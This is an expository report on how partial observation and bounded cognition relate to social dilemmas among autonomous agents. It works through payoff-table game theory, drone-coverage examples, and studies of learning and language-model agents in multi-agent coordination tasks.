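# Partial observation and bounded cognition as sources of social dilemmas among autonomous agents

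## Social dilemmas, partial observation and bounded cognition defined

Several drones must together monitor a large field. Each flies on its own battery and carries a camera that covers only the ground around it. Reaching the far edge uses the most charge. A drone that stays near the base saves that charge and can still use whatever map the others produce. But if every drone stays near the base, none of them maps the far edge, and each is worse off than if all had flown out.

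A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent does best for itself by an action that, if all take it, leaves all worse off than joint cooperation would. Economists, biologists, psychologists and political scientists have studied such situations for decades, and computer scientists now study them in software agents and robots. A social dilemma can lead a team of mapping drones to leave the far edge of an area unmapped, but so can partial observation or bounded cognition. Under partial observation, an agent receives a signal that does not fully reveal the state of the system or what the other agents did. A drone may not know that the far edge is uncovered, for example, because its camera does not reach that far. Bounded cognition is a limit on an agent's memory, look-ahead, depth of reasoning about others, or computation. A drone may have all the data it needs and still choose badly because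 its on-board computer plans only two moves ahead. Someone looking at the finished map could not tell which of these had happened.

### Two agents and four payoffs

Take just two drones. Each can fly its share of the field out to the far edge (cooperate) or hang back and rely on the other (defect). Four numbers describe what a drone earns:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
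| **Drone cooperates** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Drone defects** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

The drone earns more by defecting whatever its partner does. It gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so defection is the dominant strategy. If the drone expects its partner to cooperate with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p). The difference is 1 + p, which is positive for every p. Better information about the partner's move can therefore change the size of the advantage, but defecting always earns more. Two drones that reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Any game with the payoff order T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

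In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give it the payoffs R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. A hare is worth more when the other hunter goes for the stag, since there is less competition for hares; the book *The Stag Hunt* counts this variant as a stag hunt too. If the other hunter goes for the stag with probability p, cooperating brings 4p on average and defecting brings 3p + (1 − p), so a hunter should go for the stag whenever p is above one half. The best choice therefore depends on what the hunter believes the other will do, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is better whatever the other player does.

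An agent can have two separate motives to defect. Greed is the gain from exploiting a cooperator, T − R, and fear is the loss from cooperating with a defector, P − S. Leibo and colleagues count a payoff table as a social dilemma when R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and at least one of greed and fear is positive. The third condition rules out games in which two agents would do better by taking turns exploiting each other. The prisoner's dilemma in the table meets it narrowly, 6 against 5. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, the stag hunt has only fear, and a third game, Chicken, with T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, has only greed. As *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* points out, the two terms refer to differences between payoffs, not feelings, so they apply to a drone as well as to a person. To compare games with different scales, Valencia-Romero and Grogan (2024), in *The strategy dynamics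 of collective systems*, divide both differences by the range of the payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma in the table then has greed 0.4 and fear 0.2, and the stag hunt has greed −0.25 and fear 0.25.

Usage varies on whether the stag hunt is a social dilemma at all. Leibo and colleagues' inequalities let it in, and so does the looser wording of Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge, in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, for whom it is enough that individual rationality can lead to socially poor outcomes. The strict definition leaves it out, because hunting hare is not the best choice whatever the other hunter does. Two hunters who both end up with hares have suffered a coordination failure: they have missed an outcome that both prefer, though neither would gain by leaving it once there. The strict usage is the more helpful one when the question is what caused a loss. A believable promise from the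 partner cures a coordination failure. In the prisoner's dilemma the same promise does nothing, since a drone that is certain of its partner's cooperation still gains 2 by defecting. (Repeated play complicates this: strategies that sustain cooperation over many rounds turn a prisoner's dilemma, in effect, into a stag hunt, as *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* points out.)

### Nash equilibrium and the price of anarchy

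A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. The prisoner's dilemma has exactly one, mutual defection. The stag hunt has three: both hunters hunt the stag, both hunt hares, or both choose at random. It was an open question from the start whether real players settle on an equilibrium. In early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher persuaded a couple of colleagues to play a game with the prisoner's dilemma's payoff structure a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists.

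The price of anarchy is the total payoff in the worst equilibrium divided by the total payoff in the best possible outcome, though some authors use the inverse. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual defection yields 2 points in total and mutual cooperation yields 6, so the price of anarchy is one third. In the stag hunt it is 2 out of 8, or one quarter, which is worse even though neither hunter has a reason to defect once both cooperate. The price of anarchy measures how much a group can lose but does not identify the cause of the loss. Comparing the *best* equilibrium with the optimum distinguishes the two games, because the ratio is 8 out of 8 in the stag hunt but still 2 out of 6 in the prisoner's dilemma.

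### More than two agents

With many agents, social dilemmas mostly take one of two forms. In a public good problem, agents individually give something up to provide a benefit that all of them enjoy. Suppose four drones share a map. Each sweep takes 3 units of payoff from the drone that flies it and makes the map worth 2 units more to every drone. The group gains 5 units from a sweep, but the drone that flies it loses 1. If all four fly, each earns 5, but if only three fly, the fourth earns 6. If none fly, all earn 0. This is the only equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is zero.

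In a common resource problem, agents take instead of give. Suppose that taking an extra unit from a shared stock is worth 3 to the taker and destroys future growth worth 1 to each of four agents. The taker gains a net 2, but if all four do it, each loses 1. Both forms have standard test games, Harvest and Cleanup, which Gao and Ventresca (2026) used to train learning agents in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*. In Harvest, agents pick apples that grow back at different rates in different places. In Cleanup, waste builds up in an aquifer and slows, then stops, the growth of apples unless some agent spends its time cleaning.

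Mu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond*, set out general conditions for the many-agent case. A cooperator under full cooperation must earn more than a defector under full defection, and more than a lone cooperator among defectors. Defectors must also earn more than cooperators in the same group, either when cooperators are many or when they are few. (The survey labels the first of these fear and the second greed. The two-agent definitions suggest the reverse, since greed is the gain from defecting where others cooperate.)

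The last condition is not enough to create a dilemma. If a sweep in the map example reduced a drone's payoff by 1 unit instead of 3, a free-rider would still earn more than the contributors beside it, because it would get the same map without flying a sweep. But each drone would gain a net 1 unit by flying its own sweep, whatever the others did, so there would be no dilemma. An agent's temptation to free-ride depends on the difference between the payoffs of its own two options, not on how its payoff compares with its neighbours'.

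### What an agent can see

Payoff tables have no place for a camera with a short range, or for a battery that runs down. The standard model that does is the partially observable stochastic game. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, build it from these pieces:

- a finite set of agents, here the drones;
- a finite set of states S, where one state fixes the position and charge of every drone and the condition of every patch of ground;
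- a probability distribution b⁰ over the states in which the game may begin;
- for each agent i, a set of actions Aᵢ, such as flying north or landing;
- for each agent i, a set of observations Oᵢ, the signals that its sensors can deliver;
- probabilities P(s′, o | s, a) that the joint action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′ and gives the agents the joint observation o;
- for each agent i, a reward function Rᵢ(s, a).

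At each stage, all agents act at once, and each then receives its own reward and observation. The horizon is the number of stages. An agent's strategy assigns an action to every sequence of observations it might receive. Bernstein and colleagues explain that this is hard to solve because agents with different sensors hold different estimates of the state, and each has to account for what the others will do based on theirs. A single agent with poor sensors can keep a running estimate of the state and plan from that.

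Many authors write the observation function separately. Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning*, define it as the probability Oⁱ(s, o) that agent i observes o when the true state is s. This function can describe both noisy and coarse sensors. A noisy sensor has as many possible readings as there are states but sometimes gives the wrong one, such as a camera that registers a shadow as water. A coarse sensor has fewer possible readings than there are states, so some states look identical even when it works perfectly.

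If all the reward functions are equal, R¹ = R² = … = Rᴺ, the game is a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, as defined in *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020). This formalizes a team problem, in which the agents' interests cannot conflict and any failure must have another cause. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) describes a special case in which the agents' combined observations identify the true state, even though no single agent's observation does. For example, four drones may each see a quarter of a field and together see all of it, so a perfect radio link would give each drone the information it lacks.

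An agent in such a game may not know the state, such as whether the ground behind the hill is dry or how much charge the next drone has left. It may also not know what the other agents are doing or have done. A drone with a perfect map of the field but no view of its neighbours is ignorant only of actions. These two kinds of ignorance are easy to confuse because models differ on whether agents observe each other's actions. In the 2011 work on Dec-POMDPs, agents know only their own actions, while in the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), whether an observation includes the actions of others depends on the environment.

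The third kind is ignorance of the payoffs, one's own or those of others. A drone may see every move its neighbour makes and still not know whether the neighbour's designer rewards it for coverage or for battery life. Game theorists say that players have imperfect information when they miss some of the moves, and incomplete information when they do not know each other's payoffs. Poker has imperfect but complete information, since all players know what everyone wants. Formally, one can treat unknown payoffs as part of the state, because rewards depend on it. "The far edge is worth 5" and "the far edge is worth 1" then become two states that the sensors cannot tell apart. The distinction is still useful, because an agent that misreads the state may pick the wrong way to cooperate, while one that misreads the payoffs may be wrong about whether it is in a dilemma at all.

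### Four limits of cognition

The idea of bounded rationality goes back to Herbert Simon, who proposed in 1955 to replace the all-round rationality of "economic man" with behaviour that fits "the access to information and the computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*). Simon's phrase covers both information and computation. This report has to separate the two, because a better camera does not help a drone that cannot process the pictures, nor does a faster processor help it see behind a hill.

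Barfuss and Mann study memoryless agents, which choose an action from the current observation alone, and agents that use a short, fixed history. A memoryless drone that sees a bare patch cannot tell whether its neighbour left a moment ago or was never there.

**Look-ahead** is the number of future rounds that an agent considers when it chooses. Emery-Montemerlo, Gordon and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Solutions for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Common Payoffs*, deliberately shorten it for teams of robots. They replace the full game with a series of smaller ones and estimate the value of later rounds with a heuristic. The robots can compute the resulting plan, but it is only locally optimal, and only with respect to that heuristic.

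**Depth of reasoning about others.** An agent may consider what its partner will do, what the partner expects it to do, and so on. The learners that Leibo and colleagues trained do none of this. Each treats the other as part of the environment, so as the other learns, the environment seems to keep changing.

**Computation.** Planning for even a small game exceeds any computer's memory if the game has enough stages, because the number of possible plans grows doubly exponentially with the number of stages. Bernstein and colleagues tested a problem in which two nodes share a radio channel and a message gets through only if one node sends at a time. Each node has two actions and two possible observations, which gives it 2 complete plans for one stage, 8 for two, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and over two billion for five. On a machine with 2 gigabytes of memory, a method that kept every plan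 got through three stages. Their algorithm, which discards plans that can never be the best, got through four and kept about 1% of the four-stage plans. More memory would allow only another stage or two.

### From payoff tables to learning agents

For decades, most research on social dilemmas used payoff tables, in which cooperating is a single move. Leibo and colleagues objected in 2017 that real cooperation takes time, comes in degrees, and happens among agents who see only part of the situation. They proposed the *sequential social dilemma*, a game with many states in which whole policies rather than single moves count as cooperative or defecting.

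They built two such games on a grid. In Gathering, two players collect apples, and each can fire a beam that removes the other for a while. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey and earn more if both are nearby when it is caught. Each learner saw a window of the grid reaching 15 squares ahead and 10 from side to side, and trained its own neural network by trial and error. To test for a social dilemma, the researchers took policies from settings that had produced peaceful players and from settings that had produced aggressive ones, and matched them against each other. They used the average rewards as R, P, S and T, and applied the inequalities for payoff tables. When Gathering was a social dilemma, it was mostly a prisoner's dilemma. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of Chicken, depending on the settings.

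The players of Gathering learned to attack each other when apples were scarce or when a hit kept the rival out for long, although nobody had programmed them to attack and firing the beam earned nothing in itself. Leibo and colleagues varied the supply of apples, how long a hit player stayed out of the game, and several properties of the learners, including the size of their networks. They kept each player's viewing window the same throughout, so their experiments cannot show how much of the fighting came from the players' limited view.

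## How to tell a conflict of interest from a lack of information

A common argument explains social dilemmas among autonomous agents by what the agents cannot see or work out. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each agent maximises its own reward.
2. Each agent decides on the basis of a local view, with limited reasoning.
3. Each agent's actions affect the others in ways that it does not see or that its reward leaves out.
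4. Therefore what is best for each agent conflicts with what is best for the group.

All three premises are plausible for a fleet of drones, but the conclusion does not follow from them. Premise 2 is not necessary for a conflict, because each drone in a prisoner's dilemma does better by defecting even with a perfect map and unlimited computing power. It is also not sufficient, because drones in a team problem have no conflict, even though two that cannot see each other may fly to the same area and leave another uncovered.

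Premise 3 uses "or" to join two different claims. If a drone's reward leaves out the harm it does to others, the drone has no reason to stop even when someone shows it the harm. If the reward includes the harm but the drone's sensors miss it, the drone would change its behavior as soon as it found out. Only an effect that the reward leaves out can create a conflict of interest between a drone and the group, and such an effect doesn't always create one. For example, a drone will fly a sweep that raises its own reward on balance, even though that reward leaves out the benefit to others.

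A social dilemma arises when each agent maximises its own reward, that reward leaves out some effects on others, and those effects are large enough that the agent's best choice is not the group's. This argument does not assume any limits on what the agents can observe or how well they reason.

### Two drones and two areas

A made-up example separates the two causes. Two drones each pick one of two areas to survey. Area A is worth 10 and area B is worth 4, so the pair can earn at most 14, with one drone in each area.

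Suppose the designer splits the value of an area equally between the drones that survey it. If the other drone is at A, going to A brings 5 and going to B brings 4. If the other drone is at B, going to A brings 10 and going to B brings 2. A is the dominant choice, so both drones go there whether or not they can see each other, and the total is 10.

In a single round, this is a conflict of interest but not quite a social dilemma, since the drone that moved to B would drop from 5 to 4. Over many rounds, the drones could take turns at B and average 7 each instead of 5. But a drone that always flies to A while its partner takes turns gets 10 in half the rounds and 5 in the rest, an average of 7.5, and leaves its partner with an average of 4.5. The choice between taking turns and always flying to A is therefore a prisoner's dilemma with T = 7.5, R = 7, P = 5 and S = 4.5.

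Suppose the designer switches to a marginal-contribution reward, which is the amount the group's total would fall if the drone were absent. Two drones at A each earn 0, because either could cover A alone. If one drone sees its partner settle at A, it earns 4 by going to B, and the total is 14. One drone has to settle first, because two drones that react to each other simultaneously could keep switching places. *On Game based Distributed Approach for General Multi-agent Optimal Coverage* (2024) uses a reward of this kind, giving each agent the area that it covers and its neighbours do not, minus a penalty for energy use.

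Without sight, the new reward is not enough. If the drones run the same program and have not agreed on roles, the best they can do is to choose at random with the same odds. Let p be the probability that a drone picks A. At least one drone covers A with probability 1 − (1 − p)², and at least one covers B with probability 1 − p², so the expected total is

10[1 − (1 − p)²] + 4(1 − p²) = 4 + 20p − 14p².

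This is highest at p = 5/7, where it is 78/7, or about 11.1. Both drones go to A in 51% of the rounds and both go to B in 8%. Neither can do better by changing its own odds, because going to A brings 10(1 − p) and going to B brings 4p, which are equal at p = 5/7.

| Expected total | One drone sees the other's choice | Neither sees the other |
|---|---|---|
| **Drones split the value of a shared area** | 10 | 10 |
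| **Marginal-contribution reward** | 14 | 11.1 |

If the drones agree on roles beforehand, such as "drone 1 takes A", the total in the bottom right cell rises to 14 even when the drones cannot see. Such an agreement does not help in the top row, because the drone assigned to B would gain 1 by breaking it.

With split values and no sight, the drones lose 4 of a possible 14. Sight alone recovers nothing, the new reward alone recovers 1.1, and both together recover all 4. The loss attributed to missing sight therefore depends on the order of the repairs. Adding sight recovers nothing if the designer does it first, but 2.9 if the designer has already changed the reward. In general, a claim that poor sensors cause a certain share of a loss is incomplete without a specified reward.

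### A two-part test

The example suggests two questions to ask about any loss:

- Would it disappear if every agent had full information, including what the others are choosing?
- Would it disappear if all agents received the same reward?

The cause is missing information if only full information would remove the loss, and a conflict of interest if only a shared reward would. If either would remove it, the designer can pick the easier one. If neither works alone, the designer has to try both together, as with the two drones. A marginal-contribution reward counts as a shared reward here. It is the group's total minus what the group would earn without the drone. The drone's actions don't affect the amount subtracted, so they change its own reward by exactly as much as they change the group's total.

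*Bayesian Ignorance* (Alon, Emek and colleagues, 2010) formalises the same comparison. Its agents are either benevolent, meaning that they minimise the group's total cost, or selfish, and they have either a global or a local view. The price of anarchy measures the effect of selfishness on the total cost, and the paper proposes separate ratios to measure the effect of the local view.

In one of their constructions, only information helps. Several agents start from the same depot, and each must reach its own destination through a hub. Opening a hub costs 1, split among its users, and onward travel is free. On any given day, one hub serves all the destinations, but many other hubs also serve each destination, and nearly every agent knows only its own destination. With a global view, even selfish agents all use the one hub, at a total cost of 1. With local views, benevolent agents mostly guess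 wrong and open almost one hub each, so the total cost grows in proportion to the number of agents. A shared reward would not help, because benevolent agents already have one.

Research on coverage draws a similar distinction. *Is Limited Information Enough?* (Iwase, Beynier and colleagues, 2024) lists miscoordination and the structure of the agents' utilities as separate reasons why an equilibrium can fall short of the optimum. It relies on a theorem by Marden, one of its co-authors, for a broad class of rewards that includes the equal split above. Any equilibrium yields at least half of the optimum when every agent can evaluate every location, but it can yield as little as 1/n of the optimum when only one of n agents can evaluate some location.

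Full information does not help an agent that cannot process it, so a loss may remain after both repairs. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) deals with such cases by varying how well the agents optimise. It uses "social dilemma" for any outcome of self-interested play that is worse for the group than it could be, and sorts these outcomes into nested kinds. The widest includes losses that arise because myopic agents follow local improvements to a poor stopping point. The narrowest, a strict social dilemma, remains even when both agents choose the best response from all their strategies. Neither can then gain by changing strategy alone, but another reachable outcome would give the pair more. Losses of the widest kind occurred nearly everywhere in that model, but under this report's definition, many of them may be failures of reasoning rather than social dilemmas.

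### The electronic mail game

Missing information can prevent two agents from reaching an outcome they both want, even when both know it is available. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows this for two players who must both choose the same action from two options, when only one of them learns which action is right.

This version of the game uses two drones and numbers chosen for illustration. On three days out of four, both drones should survey a field. On the fourth there is a fire, and both should fly to the fire site. If both do the right thing, each earns 3. A drone that flies to the fire site alone loses 4. In all other cases a drone earns 0. Only drone 1 can see smoke. When it does, its radio automatically sends a message, drone 2's radio automatically confirms it, drone 1's radio confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1 in 100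 chance of being lost.

The drones can work out what to do one step at a time:

1. If drone 1 sees no smoke, it surveys the field, which is never worse for it than the fire site.
2. If drone 2 has received no message, there is almost certainly no fire and drone 1 is in the field. Drone 2 surveys the field too.
3. Suppose drone 1 sees smoke and gets no confirmation. Either its message failed, with probability 0.01, or the message arrived and the confirmation failed, with probability 0.99 × 0.01. The chance that the message failed is therefore slightly above one half, 0.5025, and in that case drone 2 is in the field. Flying to the fire brings at most 0.4975 × 3 − 0.5025 × 4, or about −0.52. Drone 1 goes to the field.
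4. Suppose drone 2 has received one message and gets no answer to its confirmation. By the same calculation, the confirmation probably failed, which puts drone 1 in the position of step 3 and therefore in the field. Drone 2 goes to the field.

The same argument applies however many confirmations arrive. After fifty confirmations, both drones know there is a fire, each knows that the other knows, and so on through many layers, but neither flies to it. They lack common knowledge, which requires the chain of "I know that you know" to continue forever.

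On a fire day, the same outcome is best for both drones, so they don't have the conflict that drives a prisoner's dilemma. Common knowledge of the fire would let them go together. By the second question of the test, though, a shared reward would also help. If both drones bore the loss when one went alone, they could follow a simple plan: drone 1 goes when it sees smoke, and drone 2 goes when it has received any message. The plan would fail in only one fire out of a hundred, and neither drone could raise the total reward by departing from it. In Rubinstein's game, the drones don't go together because they lack common knowledge of the fire and each risks bearing the loss if it goes alone.

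The result is fairly robust, and *Faulty Communication* extends it to more realistic message timing and to more than two players. But it depends on one player learning the news before the other. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, and coordination returns if messages fail rarely enough. With the numbers above, suppose that a base station radios each drone once about the fire. A drone that hears the message expects its partner to have heard it too, so flying is worthwhile if fewer than 3 in 7 messages fail, and the single broadcast then works better than an endless exchange of confirmations.

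### Language-model agents that choose alike

An experiment in *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the problem of the two drones without agreed roles. Pairs of language-model agents had ten steps to clear a list of eight targets. In one version, the agents were drones and the targets were areas of a survey grid. Both saw the whole list and shared one goal, but they chose at the same moment and could not communicate. If both picked the same area, neither surveyed it and the step was wasted.

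In a team problem where every agent saw the full state, agents that simply picked the most useful action cleared all eight targets in 40.7% of episodes. The agents shared a goal and nothing was hidden from them, so the failures came from neither conflicting interests nor a lack of information. The same agents succeeded in 96.7% of episodes when the rules required both to pick the same target at once. They tended to think alike, which helped them choose the same target but made it harder to split up.

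Yuan and colleagues also prove a limit that holds for any model. If two agents draw independently from the same probabilities over eight targets, they choose the same one with probability at least 1/8, so they choose different targets on the first step with probability at most 7/8. The bounds for the next three steps are 5/6, 3/4 and 1/2. Multiplying the four bounds gives such agents at most about a 27% chance of finishing in four steps, the fewest possible.

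Asking each agent to predict its partner's choice and respond to it raised success at dividing the targets to 72.7% but lowered success at meeting to 86.7%. When the agents had to separate, their predictions were right only about 30% of the time, and seeing the partner's earlier moves did not improve them. An agent that imagines a copy of itself learns what it would do in the copy's place, but the copy is also trying to predict the agent in this way.

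To fix this, the researchers told the agents to read from the scene which targets need one agent and which need both, and then to divide the work by role. Success at dividing rose to 99.3%. The agents needed both the role label and the instruction. When they had the instruction but identical descriptions, and the researchers removed all randomness from their answers, they succeeded in 0.7% of the episodes. Calling them "A0" and "A1" raised this to 92.7%, and calling them "leader" and "follower" raised it to 100%. In a test with coloured balls as targets, deterministic agents with the label but without the instruction completed no episode. The agents had lacked one bit of information and a rule for using it, which agreed roles provide for the two drones.

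Even a difference in what the agents saw could take the place of a role. When the researchers reversed the order of the list for one agent, plain agents succeeded at dividing in 94.7% of episodes, up from 40.7%, but their success at meeting fell from 96.7% to zero.

These percentages do not describe language models in general. The main model, Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters, was fairly small and ran with its extended reasoning switched off. Plain agents built on another model, GPT-OSS-20B, divided the targets successfully in 92.7% of the episodes. Much of the convention also comes from the instruction, which is to put the targets in a common order and take shares by role.

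The same study includes a test in which the agents' interests do conflict. In GovSim, five agents harvest from a pool of up to 100 units, and whatever they leave doubles, up to the same limit. If fewer than 5 units remain, the pool collapses. Each agent is told to maximise its own long-run harvest and sees the size of the pool and everyone's past harvests. Even so, the plain agents kept the pool from collapsing for an average of only 26.5% of the twelve rounds.

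The agents' first-round demands in one scenario point to two causes of what looks like a textbook tragedy of greed. Plain agents made a mistake in reasoning. They tended to ask for half the pool each, which is the right amount for a lone harvester but far too much for each of five. Agents that predicted the others' behaviour were responding to a real conflict, because they expected a rush and tried to harvest ahead of it. The instruction to read the scene raised survival to 85.2% without changing the rewards or adding information about the pool, so limited reasoning probably accounts for a good part of the loss. It is hard to say how much, because an instruction to divide a resource may change what the agents aim for as well as how they reason.

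### Four roles for the agents' limits

Partial observation and bounded cognition can create a social dilemma, block its cure, imitate it or remove it.

Partial observation creates a social dilemma when agents cannot tell a harmless situation from a harmful one. Suppose two drones are equally likely to face a stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 or a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, and cannot tell which. The average payoffs are R = 3.5, T = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, so defecting is the dominant choice. If the drones could recognise the stag hunt, cooperation there would be an equilibrium worth 4 to each. Because they cannot, they defect in both games.

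Even when repeated play could contain a real conflict of interest, limits on what agents observe or how far they look ahead can prevent it from doing so. For example, the two drones that split the value of a shared area might agree to take turns at B. A drone that cheats on its turn at B gains 1, because it earns 5 at A instead of 4. If its partner then goes back to flying to A every time, the cheater earns 5 instead of 10 in the next round. Over two rounds, cheating brings 10 and keeping the agreement brings 14. But a drone that looks only one round ahead counts only the gain of 1. And if the partner's camera does not reach far enough and the drones learn their rewards only after the last flight, the partner cannot detect cheating in time to respond.

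A lack of information is most likely to mislead a designer when it looks like a conflict of interest. When two drones split values, they both go to area A and leave B uncovered in every round. They do the same in about half of the rounds when they have the marginal-contribution reward but cannot see each other. Someone who watched a few rounds could easily conclude that the drones were competing in both cases. In the second case, a new reward would not help, because the drones' rewards are already aligned with the group's.

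Finally, ignorance can remove a dilemma. Suppose the two drones split the value of a shared area but cannot tell which area is worth 10 and which is worth 4. Each area is then worth 7 on average to a drone that has it alone and 3.5 to a drone that shares it. If the plan sends one drone left and the other right, neither gains by switching, and the total is 14. If both choose at random, the total averages 10.5. With a perfect map, both would choose the area worth 10, because half of 10 is more than 4, and the total would fall to 10. Alon and colleagues found that the benefit of ignorance can grow with the size of the group. They built a network in which every equilibrium among selfish agents with local views costs as little as the best possible plan. When the agents have global views, even the best equilibrium costs more, by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of agents.

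## Drone formation coverage as a test case

In formation coverage, drones (unmanned aerial vehicles, or UAVs) fly in formation to several target areas and do a job there, such as dropping supplies. The task suits the two-part test because simulating it requires specifying what each drone sees and what reward it receives. *Decentralized Consensus Inference-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Constrained UAV Pursuit-Evasion Game* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates the task with eight quadrotors, which must also avoid obstacles and a pursuer. The two target areas lie at corners of a square 16 metres across. The drones can stay together or split up. Each group size from three to eight has its own preset shape, and a group scores at a target only while it holds that shape.

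### What the drones see and what they earn

Each drone knows where the targets and the pursuer are, and detects nearby obstacles with a laser scanner. It sees another drone's position and speed only within 3 metres. It mainly lacks information about its own team. For example, two groups at different corners cannot see each other.

The reward adds up five terms, each with its own weight:

- **Formation.** For each place in the intended shape, take the distance to the nearest drone. The largest of these distances is the penalty.
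- **Navigation.** Every drone's distance from every target counts against the team, and counts more when the target is urgent.
- **Task.** The team earns a target's urgency times the number of drones in formation there. Urgency starts at 1 and falls by 0.003 per drone per step, so eight drones finish a target in about 42 steps and three drones in about 111.
- **Evasion.** The team pays for each drone within 2 metres of the pursuer, and pays more the closer the pursuer gets.
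- **Collision.** The team pays when a drone comes within half a metre of an obstacle or another drone.

All eight drones receive the same total reward, so this version is a team problem, even though the pursuer's interests oppose theirs. If the team performs worse than the best possible flight, the shortfall must come from missing information, limited reasoning or imperfect training.

How the drones are trained makes a large difference, even with the same sensors and reward. An upper layer of control picks a destination every ten steps, and a lower layer flies there, keeps the formation and avoids obstacles. When Xiang and colleagues trained the lower layer among obstacles from the start, eight drones held formation for 0.1 seconds per test episode. When they instead trained one network without obstacles and another with them, combined parts of the two and trained the result further, the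 drones held formation for 41.5 seconds and collided less often.

### A shared picture from neighbours' messages

To choose well between two targets, a drone needs some idea of where the others are going. Xiang and colleagues let drones within 3 metres of each other exchange messages, and each drone updates its own message in three stages:

1. A memory module merges the drone's last message with what the drone observes now.
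2. The drone tags each neighbour's message with a code for that neighbour's distance.
3. An attention layer, which has learned how much weight to give each message, combines them into a new message of 64 numbers. The drone sends this at the next step.

During training, another network estimates the state of the whole swarm from that message, and the training program adjusts the three stages to bring the estimate closer to the true state. In flight, the drones have no access to the true state, so they choose destinations from their own observations and from learned messages that summarise the swarm.

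Since each message builds on messages from neighbours, information can travel from drone to drone well beyond 3 metres, but it cannot cross a gap of more than 3 metres between drones. Once the swarm has split, each group has to rely on what it remembers of the other.

Xiang and colleagues compared their system with several others, all using the same lower layer. MAPPO is a standard method in which a "critic" network receives the global state during training, but each agent acts on its own observations. HASAC is newer and, like MAPPO, works without messages between agents. TarMAC and NVIF let agents exchange messages but don't train them to reconstruct the state of the whole swarm. The table gives averages over 50 test episodes, and the total also includes the navigation penalty.

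| Method | Messages | Total reward | Task | Evasion | Time near pursuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | no | −397 | 54 | −117 | 8.8 |
| HASAC | no | −381 | 106 | −139 | 11.4 |
| TarMAC | yes | −433 | 30 | −96 | 7.2 |
| NVIF | yes | −404 | 16 | −79 | 5.9 |
| Xiang and colleagues | yes | −282 | 107 | −62 | 4.5 |

Messaging alone did not help, since TarMAC, NVIF and a third messaging method, MASIA, all ended with a lower total than MAPPO, which sends no messages. HASAC did almost as well at the targets as the new system, but its drones spent two and a half times as long close to the pursuer. The new system's advantage is mainly that it does well at the targets while also keeping away from the pursuer. A final round of joint training for the two layers, rather than the messages, accounts for 70 of the 116 points by which the system beats MAPPO.

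When Xiang and colleagues ran the trained system with 15 drones instead of eight, the task reward per drone fell from 13.4 to 4.1, even though the drones still had identical interests. The researchers attribute the drop to the lower layer, where larger formations are harder to hold.

### The cost of partial observation in DroneConnect

Running the same team with and without partial observation is a more direct way to measure how much it hurts the team. *Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative UAV Deployment* (Fan, Shan and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in a task called DroneConnect, where drones act as radio relays for users who move around a square of 100 by 100 metres. All drones share one reward, which rises with the fraction of users in range and falls as users get farther from their nearest drone.

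Under full observation, each drone sees every user and every other drone. Under partial observation, it sees only what lies within its sensing radius. Communication is either free, so that every drone can message every other, or restricted to pairs with a strong enough radio link. The trained teams covered these fractions of the users:

| Observation and communication | 3 drones, 6 users | 5 drones, 10 users |
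|---|---|---|
| Full, free | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Full, restricted | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Partial, free | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Partial, restricted | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Both restrictions together lowered the smaller team's result by 5 percentage points and the larger team's by 3. These are averages over only three training runs with different random seeds, and the standard deviation across runs is 1 to 2 points. The 3-point drop is less than two standard errors, so chance could explain it.

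With restricted communication and five drones, MAPPO covered 77% of users under full observation but only 68% under partial observation, a drop of 9 percentage points. The new method's coverage dropped by 1 point. How much coverage drones lose under partial observation thus depends on what they can do with the information they have.

Fan and colleagues also tested their system with parts removed, again using five drones under both restrictions. Without messages, coverage fell from 0.76 to 0.65, and the share of covered users in range of more than one drone rose from 12% to 19%. In a separate test, the researchers kept the messages but used a plain average in place of the layer that weighs what a drone sees. Coverage fell to 0.63. These drones had the same sensors and radio links as the full system, so the 13-point drop came from how they processed the information. With three seeds, the difference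 between 0.65 and 0.63 means little, but poorer processing reduced coverage at least roughly as much as removing messages did.

Even the teams with full observation and free communication stayed below 0.84, the coverage that an offline optimiser reached for five drones when given every user's position. The comparison slightly favours the optimiser, because it solved static snapshots while the drones had to fly, but none of the gap can come from a conflict of interest.

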